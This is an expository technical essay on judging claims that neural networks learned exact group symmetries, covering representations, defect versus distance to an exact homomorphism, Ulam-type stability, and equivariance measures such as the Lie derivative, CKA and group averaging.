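# How Much Approximation a Claim of Learned Symmetry in a Neural Network Can Tolerate

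## What a claim of learned symmetry says

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps so that the network gives better answers on examples. The finished network may work very well even though its weights look like noise. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what procedure those weights carry out. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a workshop paper on networks trained to multiply, describes a central goal of the field as reverse-engineering the learned algorithm to understand the internal computations behind a correct answer.

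Some of the field's most detailed results concern symmetry. Researchers train a small network on a task such as clock arithmetic, examine its internals, and report finding an exact mathematical object, such as a set of rotations that compose the same way the numbers add. Their measurements fit this object only approximately. How much misfit a claim can tolerate depends on exactly what it asserts, and stating that precisely requires some vocabulary.

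### Groups and the matrices that stand for them

A group is a set of transformations that you can compose and undo. The twelve rotations of a clock's hour hand form one. Turning the hand by ten hours and then by three leaves it where a turn of one hour would, so on a clock 10 + 3 = 1. A group must have an element that changes nothing (the identity) and an inverse for every element, and the result must not depend on how a composition is bracketed. The order of composition does not matter on a clock, but it can in other groups. The six permutations, or rearrangements, of three objects form a group, and swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the reverse order. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group called S5.

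A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the turns of a clock hand by 0, 3, 6 and 9 hours. Shifting all four by one hour gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, and shifting again gives 2, 5, 8 and 11. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup, and they divide the clock's 12 hours into three equal parts.

A homomorphism is a map f from one group to another that preserves composition, meaning that f(xy) = f(x)f(y) for every x and y. A group representation is a homomorphism whose values are invertible matrices, so composing two elements corresponds exactly to multiplying their matrices. One representation of the clock sends k o'clock to the 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by 30k degrees. Others rotate it by 150 or 60 degrees per hour, though at 60 degrees one o'clock and seven o'clock get the same matrix. The frequency of a representation is the number of full turns the rotation makes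 as the hours go once around the clock.

An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. The rotation matrices are irreducible because no line in the plane stays in place under every rotation. (With complex numbers they do split, into pairs of single numbers, but network weights are real.) The six permutations of three objects, written as 3×3 matrices that shuffle coordinates, form a reducible representation because they all keep the vector (1, 1, 1) fixed. Removing that direction leaves a two-dimensional irreducible representation. S5 has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which sends every permutation to 1. The smallest is the sign representation, which sends a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices.

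The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotation by angle θ it is 2cos θ, which is largest at the identity, where θ is zero. One can therefore test whether c equals ab by computing the character of abc⁻¹ and checking whether it reaches its maximum.

A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output by a matching transformation. Clock addition is equivariant because moving the starting hour forward by one moves the answer forward by one. If a transformation of the input leaves the output unchanged, the function is invariant to that transformation. Clock addition is invariant to raising one input by an hour and lowering the other by an hour.

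### The two test beds

A network computes lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The first are usually the embeddings, one vector for each input symbol. The last are the logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

The best-known test case is addition modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock with a prime number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113 hours and a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those; after about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen sums correctly too. By their account, the network maps each input a to the point at angle 2πka/113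 on a circle, combines the points for a and b using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 only at the right answer. It uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the five cosines all peak together only at the right answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar pattern in a simpler network with 512 neurons and a 23-hour clock, where the weights of each neuron trace a near-perfect cosine of one frequency.

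*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) is the standard reference for permutations. Its network takes an ordered pair of elements of S5 and should output their product. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and was trained on 40 percent of the 14,400 entries in the multiplication table. Chughtai and colleagues argue that it uses a generalisation of the clock procedure, in which the embeddings hold the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ, the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output layer scores each candidate c by the character of abc⁻¹. For the clock, that character is exactly twice the cosine above. Their main network learned two of the six available representations, sign and standard, whose characters together account for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Other researchers have since proposed rival explanations of such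 permutation networks, some based on cosets.

### Why the fit is never exact

Training adjusts weights to produce right answers, and an answer is right as long as the correct option has the highest logit. No term in the usual training objective measures whether ρ(a)ρ(b) equals ρ(ab). Weights that satisfy this equation exactly are also extremely rare. For example, a 2×2 matrix has four free entries, and the matrices that return to the identity after exactly twelve multiplications fill no volume in that four-dimensional space. Training moves in finite steps from a random start, so it may approach this set without ever reaching it.

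There is a theorem that fits this picture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied an idealised two-layer network that trains continuously on the complete multiplication table of a finite group. They proved that, with probability one, each neuron sheds every irreducible representation except one and its complex conjugate. But it does so in the limit, as training time goes to infinity. A real run stops, and whatever the neuron has not yet shed is still there. Even an endless run would meet the limits of the hardware, because the cosine of a 113th of a turn has infinitely many digits and a computer keeps only some of them. (The sign representation, with entries of +1 and −1, escapes this last problem.)

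How large the misfit looks depends a good deal on where one measures it. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the part of the final weight matrix that the five frequencies miss is under 0.55 percent of the matrix's size, while the cosine formula for the logits leaves 5 percent of their variance unexplained. The gap is wider in the permutation network. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard representation's matrices from the hidden activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, yet about 12 percent of the variance of the same neurons lies outside anything the representation predicts. The tiny error is less impressive than it looks, because they obtained it by looking only within the subspace that the entries of ρ(ab) span. If the activations fill that subspace, a suitable change of coordinates will produce the right matrices almost automatically.

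### Four claims of rising strength

"The network has learned the symmetry of the clock" can mean at least four things.

1. The outputs are equivariant. Move an input on by an hour and the output moves on by an hour.
2. The activations transform in a regular way. For each shift g there is a single matrix T(g) that carries the activations for hour x to those for hour x + g, whatever x is.
3. The fitted matrices form a group representation, so that T(g)T(h) = T(g + h).
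4. The network computes its answer by means of that representation.

The right answers to clock sums are equivariant, so any network that gets every sum right has equivariant answers. Equivariance of the logits is a stricter requirement, and an accurate network can fail to meet it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on a 59-hour clock and found one whose logits, for each frequency w, closely follow |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). Adding one to a moves the peak of the second factor forward by one hour, as it should, but it also changes the first factor and therefore the height of the peak. Anyone making a claim about "the output" should therefore specify whether they mean the answers or the logits.

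A network can give equivariant answers without any order among its activations. For example, a network that adds hours on a twelve-hour clock could assign each hour a random point in the plane and look up every sum in a memorised table of 144 entries. Its answers would be perfect, but almost certainly no 2×2 matrix would carry each hour's point to the next hour's, because two of the moves determine the matrix and the other ten are unlikely to fit it. If the network instead had twelve dimensions and the twelve points were linearly independent, a suitable matrix would always exist, however haphazard the points. A report of regular activations is therefore informative only if the points greatly outnumber the dimensions, or if matrices fitted on some inputs also predict others.

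Regular activations guarantee a group representation if the matrices fit perfectly for every hour and the activations span the space the matrices act on. In that case, T(g)T(h) and T(g + h) both take the activations for x to those for x + g + h, so the two must be equal. The two claims can therefore differ only where the fit is approximate or leaves out some cases, which are the conditions researchers work under. Suppose a network spaces its hours 29 degrees apart, starting from twelve o'clock, which leaves a gap of 41 degrees between eleven and twelve. Someone who fits the shifts only on cases that never cross twelve will find that a shift of one hour is an exact rotation by 29 degrees and a shift of eleven hours is an exact rotation by 319 degrees. Together these shifts should return the hand to its start, but they rotate it by only 348 degrees, which leaves it 12 degrees short.

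A network's activations may also contain a perfect representation that has no effect on its output. If we added an exact circle of hours to the lookup-table network, in coordinates that the table never uses, we could delete the circle without changing any answers. Real networks come close to this. The embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' network contain six frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five. In one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined, three circles reached 99.7 percent accuracy by themselves. Three more were plainly visible in the embeddings and reached 16.7 percent, which is better than guessing among 59 answers, but they played no significant part in the network's final predictions.

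A network can rely on a circle without composing rotations. Zhong and colleagues describe a second procedure, which they call the Pizza, that averages the two points instead. To add ten and three on a clock, for example, it takes the midpoint between ten o'clock, at 300 degrees, and three o'clock, at 90. The midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30, which is one o'clock, the correct answer. The procedure struggles with opposite hours, such as one and seven, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. A network therefore needs several circles, so that some can handle the pairs that others can't. When Zhong and colleagues cut one network down to a single circle, the averaging formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the rotation formula about 75 percent.

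They believed, as Nanda and colleagues had reported, that networks with ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, do compose rotations. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They compared 703 trained networks and found almost the same geometry with and without trainable attention, the disc that results from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the rotation-composing circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their analysis may not settle the question, because it assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, and it covers only modular addition. Nobody in this dispute doubts the circles in the embeddings, but researchers still disagree about what the network does with them, even though it is the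 most closely studied network in the field.

### Ulam's question

Suppose a researcher has fitted matrices that nearly compose. The question is whether a true representation lies close to them. Stanisław Ulam raised this problem for maps between groups in a 1940 talk to the mathematics club of the University of Wisconsin, as Jung (2013) recounts in *On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation*. Given two groups, the second with a notion of distance, Ulam asked whether for every tolerance ε there is a δ such that, if a map h from the first group to the second keeps h(xy) within δ of h(x)h(y) for all x and y, then some exact homomorphism lies within ε of h everywhere.

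The question relates two quantities, which *On Ulam Stability* (Burger, Ozawa and Thom, 2010) defines for maps μ into unitary matrices. These matrices preserve lengths, as rotations do. The paper measures the size ‖A‖ of a matrix by its operator norm, the most it can stretch any vector of length one.

- The defect of μ is the largest value of ‖μ(xy) − μ(x)μ(y)‖ over all pairs x and y.
- The distance to the exact object compares μ with a homomorphism ν by the largest value of ‖μ(x) − ν(x)‖ over all x, and then takes the smallest such value that any ν can achieve.

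The 29-degree clock shows the difference between defect and distance. Let μ send hour k to a rotation by 29k degrees, for k from 0 to 11. Two hours compose exactly if their sum is less than 12. Otherwise the result is off by 12 degrees, so the defect is about 0.21 in operator norm. The distance is measured to the nearest homomorphism from the clock into rotations. Any such homomorphism must send one o'clock to a multiple of 30 degrees, because twelve steps must lead back to the start. The nearest is the ordinary clock, which sends hour k to a rotation by 30k degrees. It differs from μ by k degrees at hour k, so the largest difference is 11 degrees and the distance is about 0.19.

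It is easy to show that a map near an exact representation always has a small defect. Burger and colleagues note that the defect is at most three times the distance. If ν is an exact homomorphism within D of μ, then μ(xy) is within D of ν(xy), which equals ν(x)ν(y). Replacing ν(x) by μ(x) changes this product by at most D, and then replacing ν(y) by μ(y) changes it by at most D again, because multiplying by a unitary matrix does not magnify errors. So μ(xy) is within 3D of μ(x)μ(y).

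Researchers need the converse because the distance is what matters, but the defect is easier to compute. They can compute the defect directly from their fitted matrices by checking pairs, whereas finding the distance involves a search over every exact representation. Ulam's question is whether a small defect guarantees a small distance, and a theorem of David Kazhdan's implies that it does for unitary matrices and finite groups. Applying this to a network is an inference that treats matrices fitted to activations as the map μ. Such matrices are seldom exactly unitary, and the researcher may have fitted them on only some of the inputs.

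## Measuring the deviation from exact symmetry

A researcher has to fit a matrix for each group element to a trained network's activations before computing any defect. Both the fitting and the later averaging of errors involve choices, and some of these can change the reported deviation by a factor of ten or a hundred for the same network.

### Fitting the matrices

Let φ(x) be the activations at some layer for input x, and let gx be the input after transformation g. The aim is to find one matrix T(g) such that φ(gx) ≈ T(g)φ(x) for every x. Fitting such a matrix goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which applied the method to image features. The fitting procedure now usually has four steps.

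1. Record the activations for a set of inputs and for transformed copies of the same inputs.
2. Choose the subspace of activations to work in.
3. Find the T(g) that minimises the sum of ‖φ(gx) − T(g)φ(x)‖² over these inputs, often with a constant vector added to T(g)φ(x).
4. Measure the error on inputs that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

The last step matters because a large matrix can fit almost anything. In an experiment on hand-designed image features, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted matrices with about a million entries to 1,000 images. Plain least squares overfitted badly, and they did better by allowing only five nonzero entries in each row. For a half-turn of the image, the true matrix only shuffles the features, and the sparse fit had zero error on 1,000 new images. Least squares and ridge regression, which favours small entries, both failed to find the shuffle, so these standard methods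 made an exact symmetry look approximate.

The choice of test inputs can matter just as much. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, trained transformers to track the order of five objects as pairs of them swap places, so the group is again S5. Yang then fitted one matrix and one constant vector for each of ten swaps. The error was 0.26 on the arrangements used for fitting and 0.79 on held-out arrangements. Always predicting the average activation would give an error of about 1. The same procedure gave a held-out error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on artificial activations built from exact S5 matrices, so the procedure itself did not cause the large held-out error.

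Maps that work for single steps may still fail to compose. Yang also gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, descriptions of containers that someone empties or fills with a colour. At layer 28 of 36, the fitted map for a single action missed its target by 0.52 of the distance that the activations moved. Two maps applied in succession missed by 0.81. A single map fitted directly to both actions missed by only 0.44, so a better map existed and the composition of the fitted ones did not find it. (These actions do not form a group, since refilling a container destroys the record of its old colour, but the same test applies to groups.)

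### Choosing the subspace and the scale

A layer may have thousands of dimensions, with most of the variation in a few of them. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) keeps the leading directions that together account for 99 percent of the variance, because including the rest makes the calculation numerically unstable.

Measuring only some directions can hide a deviation, as happened when Chughtai and colleagues looked only within the subspace their representation predicted. It is safer to choose the directions by their variance on the fitting inputs and to report how much variance is left out. This can still miss a deviation, because a later layer can magnify a direction that has very little variance.

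The scale of the axes matters too. Suppose a network stores the hours of the clock on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Moving the hand by three hours then multiplies the activations by the matrix with rows (0, −3) and (1/3, 0). Four applications return every point to its start, so the representation is exact. But the matrix stretches some vectors threefold, so it is not a rotation, and theorems about unitary matrices do not apply to it.

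Whitening solves this by rescaling the activations to have the same variance in every direction, which turns the ellipse into a circle. If the inputs include all their own transformed copies and the fit is exact, whitening makes the matrices length-preserving. Under these conditions, T(g) only shuffles the set of activations, so it cannot change their covariance. After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix, and only length-preserving matrices leave it unchanged. Whitening also magnifies noise in directions with little variance, which is another reason to drop those directions first.

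### Two formulas

For a fitted family of matrices, the defect is the largest value of ‖T(g)T(h) − T(gh)‖ over all g and h. A researcher can also report the mean over the |G|² pairs in the group:

δ_mean = (1/|G|²) · sum over g, h of ‖T(g)T(h) − T(gh)‖

For a function f, such as a layer or a whole network, the equivariance error at input x is

E(g, x) = ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖

where ρ(g) is the transformation that the output ought to undergo. Sometimes the task dictates ρ(g). If it doesn't, the researcher can use the fitted T(g).

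A small equivariance error limits the defect. Suppose T(g)φ(x) is within ε of φ(gx) for every input x and every transformation g, and no fitted matrix T(g) stretches a vector by more than a factor of L. Then T(h)φ(x) is within ε of φ(hx). Applying T(g) magnifies that error to at most Lε and adds another ε, so T(g)T(h)φ(x) is within (L + 1)ε of φ(ghx). Since T(gh)φ(x) is also within ε of φ(ghx), T(g)T(h) and T(gh) differ by at most (L + 2)ε on any activation vector. This bound needs a good fit on every input, which is why Yang's held-out errors are so damaging. It also does not cover directions that the activations never enter.

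A small defect does not show that the matrices fit. Ridge regression shrinks matrices towards zero. If it turned each exact rotation R(g) into cR(g), the defect would be c − c², which is 0.09 whether c is 0.9 or 0.1. If every matrix were zero, the defect would be zero. Checking inverses can reveal this shrinkage, because T(g)T(g⁻¹) should be the identity but would differ from it by 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0.99 when c is 0.1.

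The same weakness can affect measures that learn the rule of composition. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) computes a defect for phrases instead of group elements. The defect is the mean squared error of an operator trained to predict a transformer's vector for a combined phrase from the vectors for its parts. Across small transformers trained on commands such as "jump twice", with varying amounts of nonsense words mixed in, this error predicted accuracy on unfamiliar combinations with an R² of 0.73. But when a connecting word joins two phrases, the operator's target is the average of the two phrases' vectors, so it could reach zero error by averaging, whatever the network had learned.

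### Which norm, and which average

The main alternative to the operator norm, which records only the largest stretch, is the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm. For an n×n matrix A with entries a_ij, it is

‖A‖_hs = √((1/n) · sum of |a_ij|²)

which is the root-mean-square stretch over all directions. Take the 100×100 identity matrix and flip the sign of one diagonal entry. The difference between the two matrices has a single nonzero entry, −2. Its operator norm is 2, and its normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(4/100) = 0.2. As Gowers and Hatami note in *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups* (2015), two unitary matrices can be at most 2 apart in the normalised norm. The same limit holds for the operator norm. So by one measure the two matrices are as far apart as unitary matrices can be, and by the other they are a tenth of the way there. In 10,000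 dimensions the second figure would fall to 0.02 and the first would still be 2.

The operator norm suits a claim about every possible activation, because it bounds the error on all of them. But neither norm depends on where the activations lie. The network's typical error is large if the flipped coordinate carries nearly all the activity, despite the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of 0.2, and zero if that coordinate carries none, despite the operator norm of 2. Whitening the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction, solves this problem for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which then equals the root-mean-square error on the activations divided by their root-mean-square size.

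The choice of norm also determines which theorems are available. *Stability of group relations under small Hilbert-Schmidt perturbations* (2017) discusses whether matrices that almost commute, meaning that the order of multiplication hardly matters, must be close to matrices that commute exactly. The answer depends on the norm and the kind of matrix. *Local Hilbert–Schmidt stability* (2023) reports that the answer is yes for the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which averages over directions. This norm is less helpful for group representations. Kazhdan's theorem is about the operator norm, and *On uniform Hilbert Schmidt stability of groups* (2020) explains that no equally general guarantee exists for finite groups in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm if the exact representation must have the same dimension as the approximate one. A researcher who has measured only an average over directions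 therefore cannot use Kazhdan's theorem.

Averaging over pairs of group elements raises a similar problem. If one pair in a hundred has a defect of 1 and the rest have none, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.01. The mean summarises typical behaviour better, but it is the same for one complete failure as for a hundred errors of 0.01. The clock with hours 29 degrees apart lies between these extremes, with a defect of 0.21 for the 66 pairs of hours that cross twelve and zero for the other 78, so the mean is 0.10. Finding the true maximum requires checking every pair, which is easy for the 14,400 pairs in S5. A random sample can miss a rare failure unless it is large enough.

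An error in activations also has to be measured relative to something, since halving all the activations would halve the error. We can divide it by the size of the activations or by the distance they move. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) divides by the distance, as does Yang for the language model. Suppose the activations have length 100, the transformation moves them by 1, and the fitted matrix misses by 0.9. The error is 0.9 percent of their size and 90 percent of their movement. Only the second percentage shows that the matrix does barely better than leaving the activations alone, which would give an error of 100 percent.

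Dividing by movement makes small errors look large when the activations hardly move. Yang's language-model maps had a higher error on the smallest fifth of movements (0.56) than on the largest fifth (0.39). Dividing by a fixed reference can instead make the error look small when the activations have collapsed together. In one of Yang's transformers, which had 121 states to track, the error before training was only 0.09, although a decoder could identify the state just 3 percent of the time. After training, the decoder succeeded 90 percent of the time and the error had risen to 0.81. An error is therefore hard to interpret without evidence that the activations distinguish the inputs.

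### The Lie derivative

Some groups are continuous, such as the rotations of an image by any angle, and for these a researcher can study very small transformations. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform the input by a small amount t, undo the matching transformation on the output, and compute how fast the result changes as t leaves zero:

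Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0

"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" measures how a function's result changes when its input is transformed slightly and the transformation is undone on its output. For an equivariant function f the result does not change, so the Lie derivative Lf is zero. The paper defines local equivariance error as the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs. By the chain rule, the derivative for a whole network is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is that layer's own error, magnified or shrunk by the later layers, so the method can locate the layers that break the symmetry.

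Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in the image, which largely builds in symmetry under shifts. Vision transformers lack this built-in symmetry. More accurate models had smaller symmetry errors, and convolutional models had no significant advantage over other models of equal accuracy. Much of the error came from aliasing, which occurs when a layer produces detail too fine for its grid of positions. The detail then appears as a false coarse pattern, which moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. Errors were larger on test images than on training images and larger still on medical images unlike the training data, so a symmetry measured on familiar inputs may not extend to others.

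A finite group has no arbitrarily small transformations, so this measure cannot be used for S5 or for addition modulo 113. On continuous groups it tests only arbitrarily small transformations, so a model could pass on every image in a sample and still fail under a large rotation. The researcher must also know ρ, which is easy for a classifier's final scores, since they should not change at all, but much harder for hidden layers.

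### Splitting the error by irreducible representation

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, average over the whole group instead. They mainly study PET, a transformer that predicts the energy of a collection of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in the material. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces. PET's architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry, so the model learns it from randomly rotated training examples. The version they analysed most closely has two message-passing layers, each with two transformer layers, and represents each atom by 256 numbers and each link between neighbouring atoms by 128.

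To measure the equivariance error, they rotate the input in many ways, run the model on each version, and rotate every answer back. An equivariant model would give the same answer each time, so the spread of the answers measures the deviation. For an output that should transform by the irreducible representation ρ_α, the error A_α satisfies

A_α² = average over g of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖average over g of ρ_α(g)⁻¹f(gx)‖²

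The median ratio of the error from broken symmetry to the model's ordinary prediction error was 10 percent for energy, 31 percent for forces and 26 percent for stress. Broken symmetry was therefore a minor part of the model's error, although it was not negligible for forces.

Hidden layers have no prescribed ρ_α, so for these Domina and colleagues ask how much of the activity t belongs to each irreducible representation. If d_α is the dimension of the representation and χ_α its character, the amount is

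B_α = d_α² · average over g of ‖average over h of χ_α(h⁻¹)t(hgx)‖²

and these amounts add up to the average of ‖t‖² over the group. The formula also works for finite groups. For clock arithmetic it gives the strength of each frequency, which is the kind of quantity Nanda and colleagues used to pick out their five.

The split can explain why a network fails to learn. Domina and colleagues trained PET on a quantity that changes sign under reflection but not under rotation, using 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a small molecule. For about 120 passes through the data, the error did not improve and the hidden layers contained almost nothing with that symmetry. Then the missing component appeared and the error dropped steeply. The standard model never learned another target, a part of the electron density with very fine angular detail, but supplying finer angular information at the input solved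 the problem. Without that information, the model ended up predicting zeros, and its equivariance error fell as it did so, because zero is perfectly equivariant. A low A_α is therefore meaningful only alongside the size and accuracy of the predictions.

B_α fails to detect a different kind of error. Suppose a model predicts every force correctly except that it swaps the x and z components. Its outputs still belong entirely to the representation for vectors, so B_α does not register the error. But A_α is about 94 percent of the size of the force, because the rotated-back predictions average to a third of the true force and √(1 − 1/9) ≈ 0.94. Belonging to the right representation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for equivariance. Both quantities are averages over the group, so a failure at a few orientations contributes little. They also require a group with a well-defined average,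 which the Lorentz group of special relativity, for example, lacks.

### Testing without a known action

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) propose two tests that require neither ρ nor fitting any matrices. Both compare the activations for a set of inputs with those for the transformed inputs.

The first measure uses mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another, in bits. If a layer is equivariant, some invertible map carries φ(x) to φ(gx), so each determines the other. The normalised score 2I/(H + H′) must then equal 1, where I is their mutual information and H and H′ are the information contents of the two sets of activations. Schlesinger and colleagues ran two standard image filters on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels and grouped the outputs coarsely. The Laplacian filter, which treats all four sides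 of a pixel alike, scored 1 for every quarter-turn. The Sobel filter, which responds to changes from left to right, scored 0.195 for a quarter-turn and 1 for a half-turn. A half-turn reverses the sign of the Sobel filter's output, and the score counts this as equivariance without the sign change having to be specified.

A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 is only weak evidence of learned symmetry. The lookup-table network would score 1 even though its points are random, because each point determines the next hour's point. Fine-grained outputs are also a problem, because when nearly every output is unique, each original determines its partner under almost any pairing. The Laplacian filter gave 45,707 distinct outputs, and randomly re-pairing originals with transformed copies still gave 14.4 bits of mutual information. With 486 coarse outputs, the true pairs gave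 7.3 bits and the shuffled pairs 0.8. The problem is worst for real activations, which are continuous.

The second test, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is practical for real networks. Subtract the mean from the activations, then let K be the table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, and K′ the same table for the transformed inputs. The score is

CKA = (sum of K_ij K′_ij) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

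where ‖K‖ is the root of the summed squared entries. If the transformation acts on the activations by a length-preserving matrix, it leaves all dot products unchanged, the tables match and the score is 1. Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks that process points in the plane, using 1 − CKA and a normalised form of the Lie derivative measure. Lower numbers should mean better symmetry.

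| Network | 1 − CKA | Lie derivative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Trained with rotated examples | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.042 | 0.64 |
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.25 |

CKA ranks the networks correctly, but the Lie derivative measure does not. The Lie derivative measure gives the exactly equivariant network the worst score because the assumed ρ was wrong for features that rotate with the input. It gives the untrained network the best score because that network's features hardly respond to the input. This does not undermine Gruver and colleagues' results for classifiers, where the correct ρ is known.

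Training on rotated examples usually raised the final layer's CKA across six tasks, including image recognition and fluid flow, and several architectures with ten training runs each. The exception was colouring black-and-white images, probably because that task depends more on texture than on position.

CKA can also err in both directions. It can be too low when an exact symmetry acts on the activations by some other kind of map. When Schlesinger and colleagues added squared features to the Laplacian's output, the representation was still exactly equivariant, but CKA fell to 0.74. Fitted matrices also had relative errors near 0.7, because no matrix describes how the squares change. CKA for the Sobel filter was 0.007 with the same features, so it still clearly separated the two cases.

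A high CKA score can also be misleading. CKA equals 1 if the activations ignore the transformation, so it cannot distinguish equivariance from invariance. Lin and colleagues' method scores the two separately. In ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, their equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and declined with depth, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that this method misclassifies an exact symmetry as lost information if the transformation mixes a layer's channels. A high CKA also does not identify which representation a network uses. That requires other evidence, such as how closely the network's logits match each candidate representation's predictions or how concentrated its neurons are on cosets.

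CKA is least useful for deciding how much deviation to tolerate. Schlesinger and colleagues took an equivariant network whose true ρ they knew and rotated its input by about 115 degrees, an angle that does not fit the pixel grid. When they discarded some of the grid points, the equivariance error rose from 13 to 22 percent of the size of the activations, but CKA only went from 0.9994 to 0.9995.

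## Finding the nearest exact symmetry

The defect and the equivariance error measure how badly something breaks a law, but a claim of learned symmetry also needs a nearby exact object. If a researcher already knows how the transformations act on a function's inputs and outputs, one round of averaging produces an exactly symmetric function nearby. If the matrices come from a fit, the researcher has to repeat the averaging, and stability theorems give conditions under which an exact answer must exist.

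### When the transformations are known

Take a function f, such as a whole network, whose output is a vector. Suppose the group is finite and acts on the outputs by known matrices that preserve length. Write gx for a transformed input and gf(x) for a transformed output, and suppose that f(gx) is within ε of gf(x) for every g and x. Now define

F(x) = (1/|G|) · sum over g of g⁻¹f(gx)

Each term undoes on the output the transformation applied to the input, as Domina and colleagues did when they rotated PET's answers back.

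F is always exactly equivariant. Replacing x by hx turns each term of the average into g⁻¹f(ghx). If k = gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, and the term equals hk⁻¹f(kx). k runs through the whole group as g does, so F(hx) is h times the average of k⁻¹f(kx), which is hF(x).

F is also within ε of f everywhere. The difference F(x) − f(x) is the average over g of g⁻¹(f(gx) − gf(x)), and each term has length at most ε because f(gx) − gf(x) does and g⁻¹ does not change lengths.

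Every equivariant function is at a distance from f of at least half f's largest equivariance error. If an equivariant function lies within D of f everywhere, then f(gx) and gf(x) are both within D of the same vector, so they are at most 2D apart. For example, a function is odd if f(−x) = −f(x). For f(x) = x³ + 0.1, the two sides differ by 0.2 at every x, so any odd function is at least 0.1 away from f. Averaging f(x) with −f(−x) gives x³, which is odd and differs from f by exactly 0.1.

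Another symmetric function can have a smaller worst-case error than the average. Suppose a score should be the same at all twelve hours of the clock, but is 1 at twelve o'clock and 0 at the other hours. The average is 1/12 everywhere, so it is off by 11/12 at twelve o'clock. A constant score of 1/2 is off by 1/2 at every hour. But the average has a much smaller mean squared error, 0.08 compared with 0.25.

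*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) splits a function into its average F and a remainder that averages to zero, and shows that the two are orthogonal. F is therefore the closest equivariant function in mean square, provided that transforming the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. The error A_α that Domina and colleagues measured for PET is the distance between the model and its average F, taken over all the rotated copies of an input.

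For groups without a well-defined average, such as the Lorentz group, *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) defines the nearest equivariant function directly, as the one with the smallest mean squared difference from f on the actual distribution of inputs. The paper has to assume that the equivariant functions form a closed set to guarantee that a nearest one exists.

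McNeela (2023), in *Almost Equivariance via Lie Algebra Convolutions*, applies Ulam's question to neural networks. McNeela calls f ε-almost equivariant if f(gx) is always within ε of gf(x), and asks whether a fully equivariant map must lie nearby. The stability theorems in the paper cover a different property, that of nearly preserving distances. Hyers and Ulam's theorem gives an exactly distance-preserving map within 10ε, while Fickett's has a bound of 27ε^(1/2ⁿ) in n dimensions. With n = 10 and an ε of one millionth, Fickett's bound is still almost 27, which is too loose to be useful for a network's activations. McNeela leaves to future work the question of when an almost equivariant function can be made exactly equivariant. The average F always achieves this if the group is finite and acts on vectors by length-preserving matrices. McNeela's setting also includes curved output spaces, where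 averaging may fail because adding two points can give something outside the space.

### The cost of an exact average

Computing F(x) takes one evaluation of f per group element, which is 120 for S5 but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for the permutations of 20 objects. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) improves already-trained models by averaging them over a random sample of transformations from a continuous group, so the result is only approximately equivariant.

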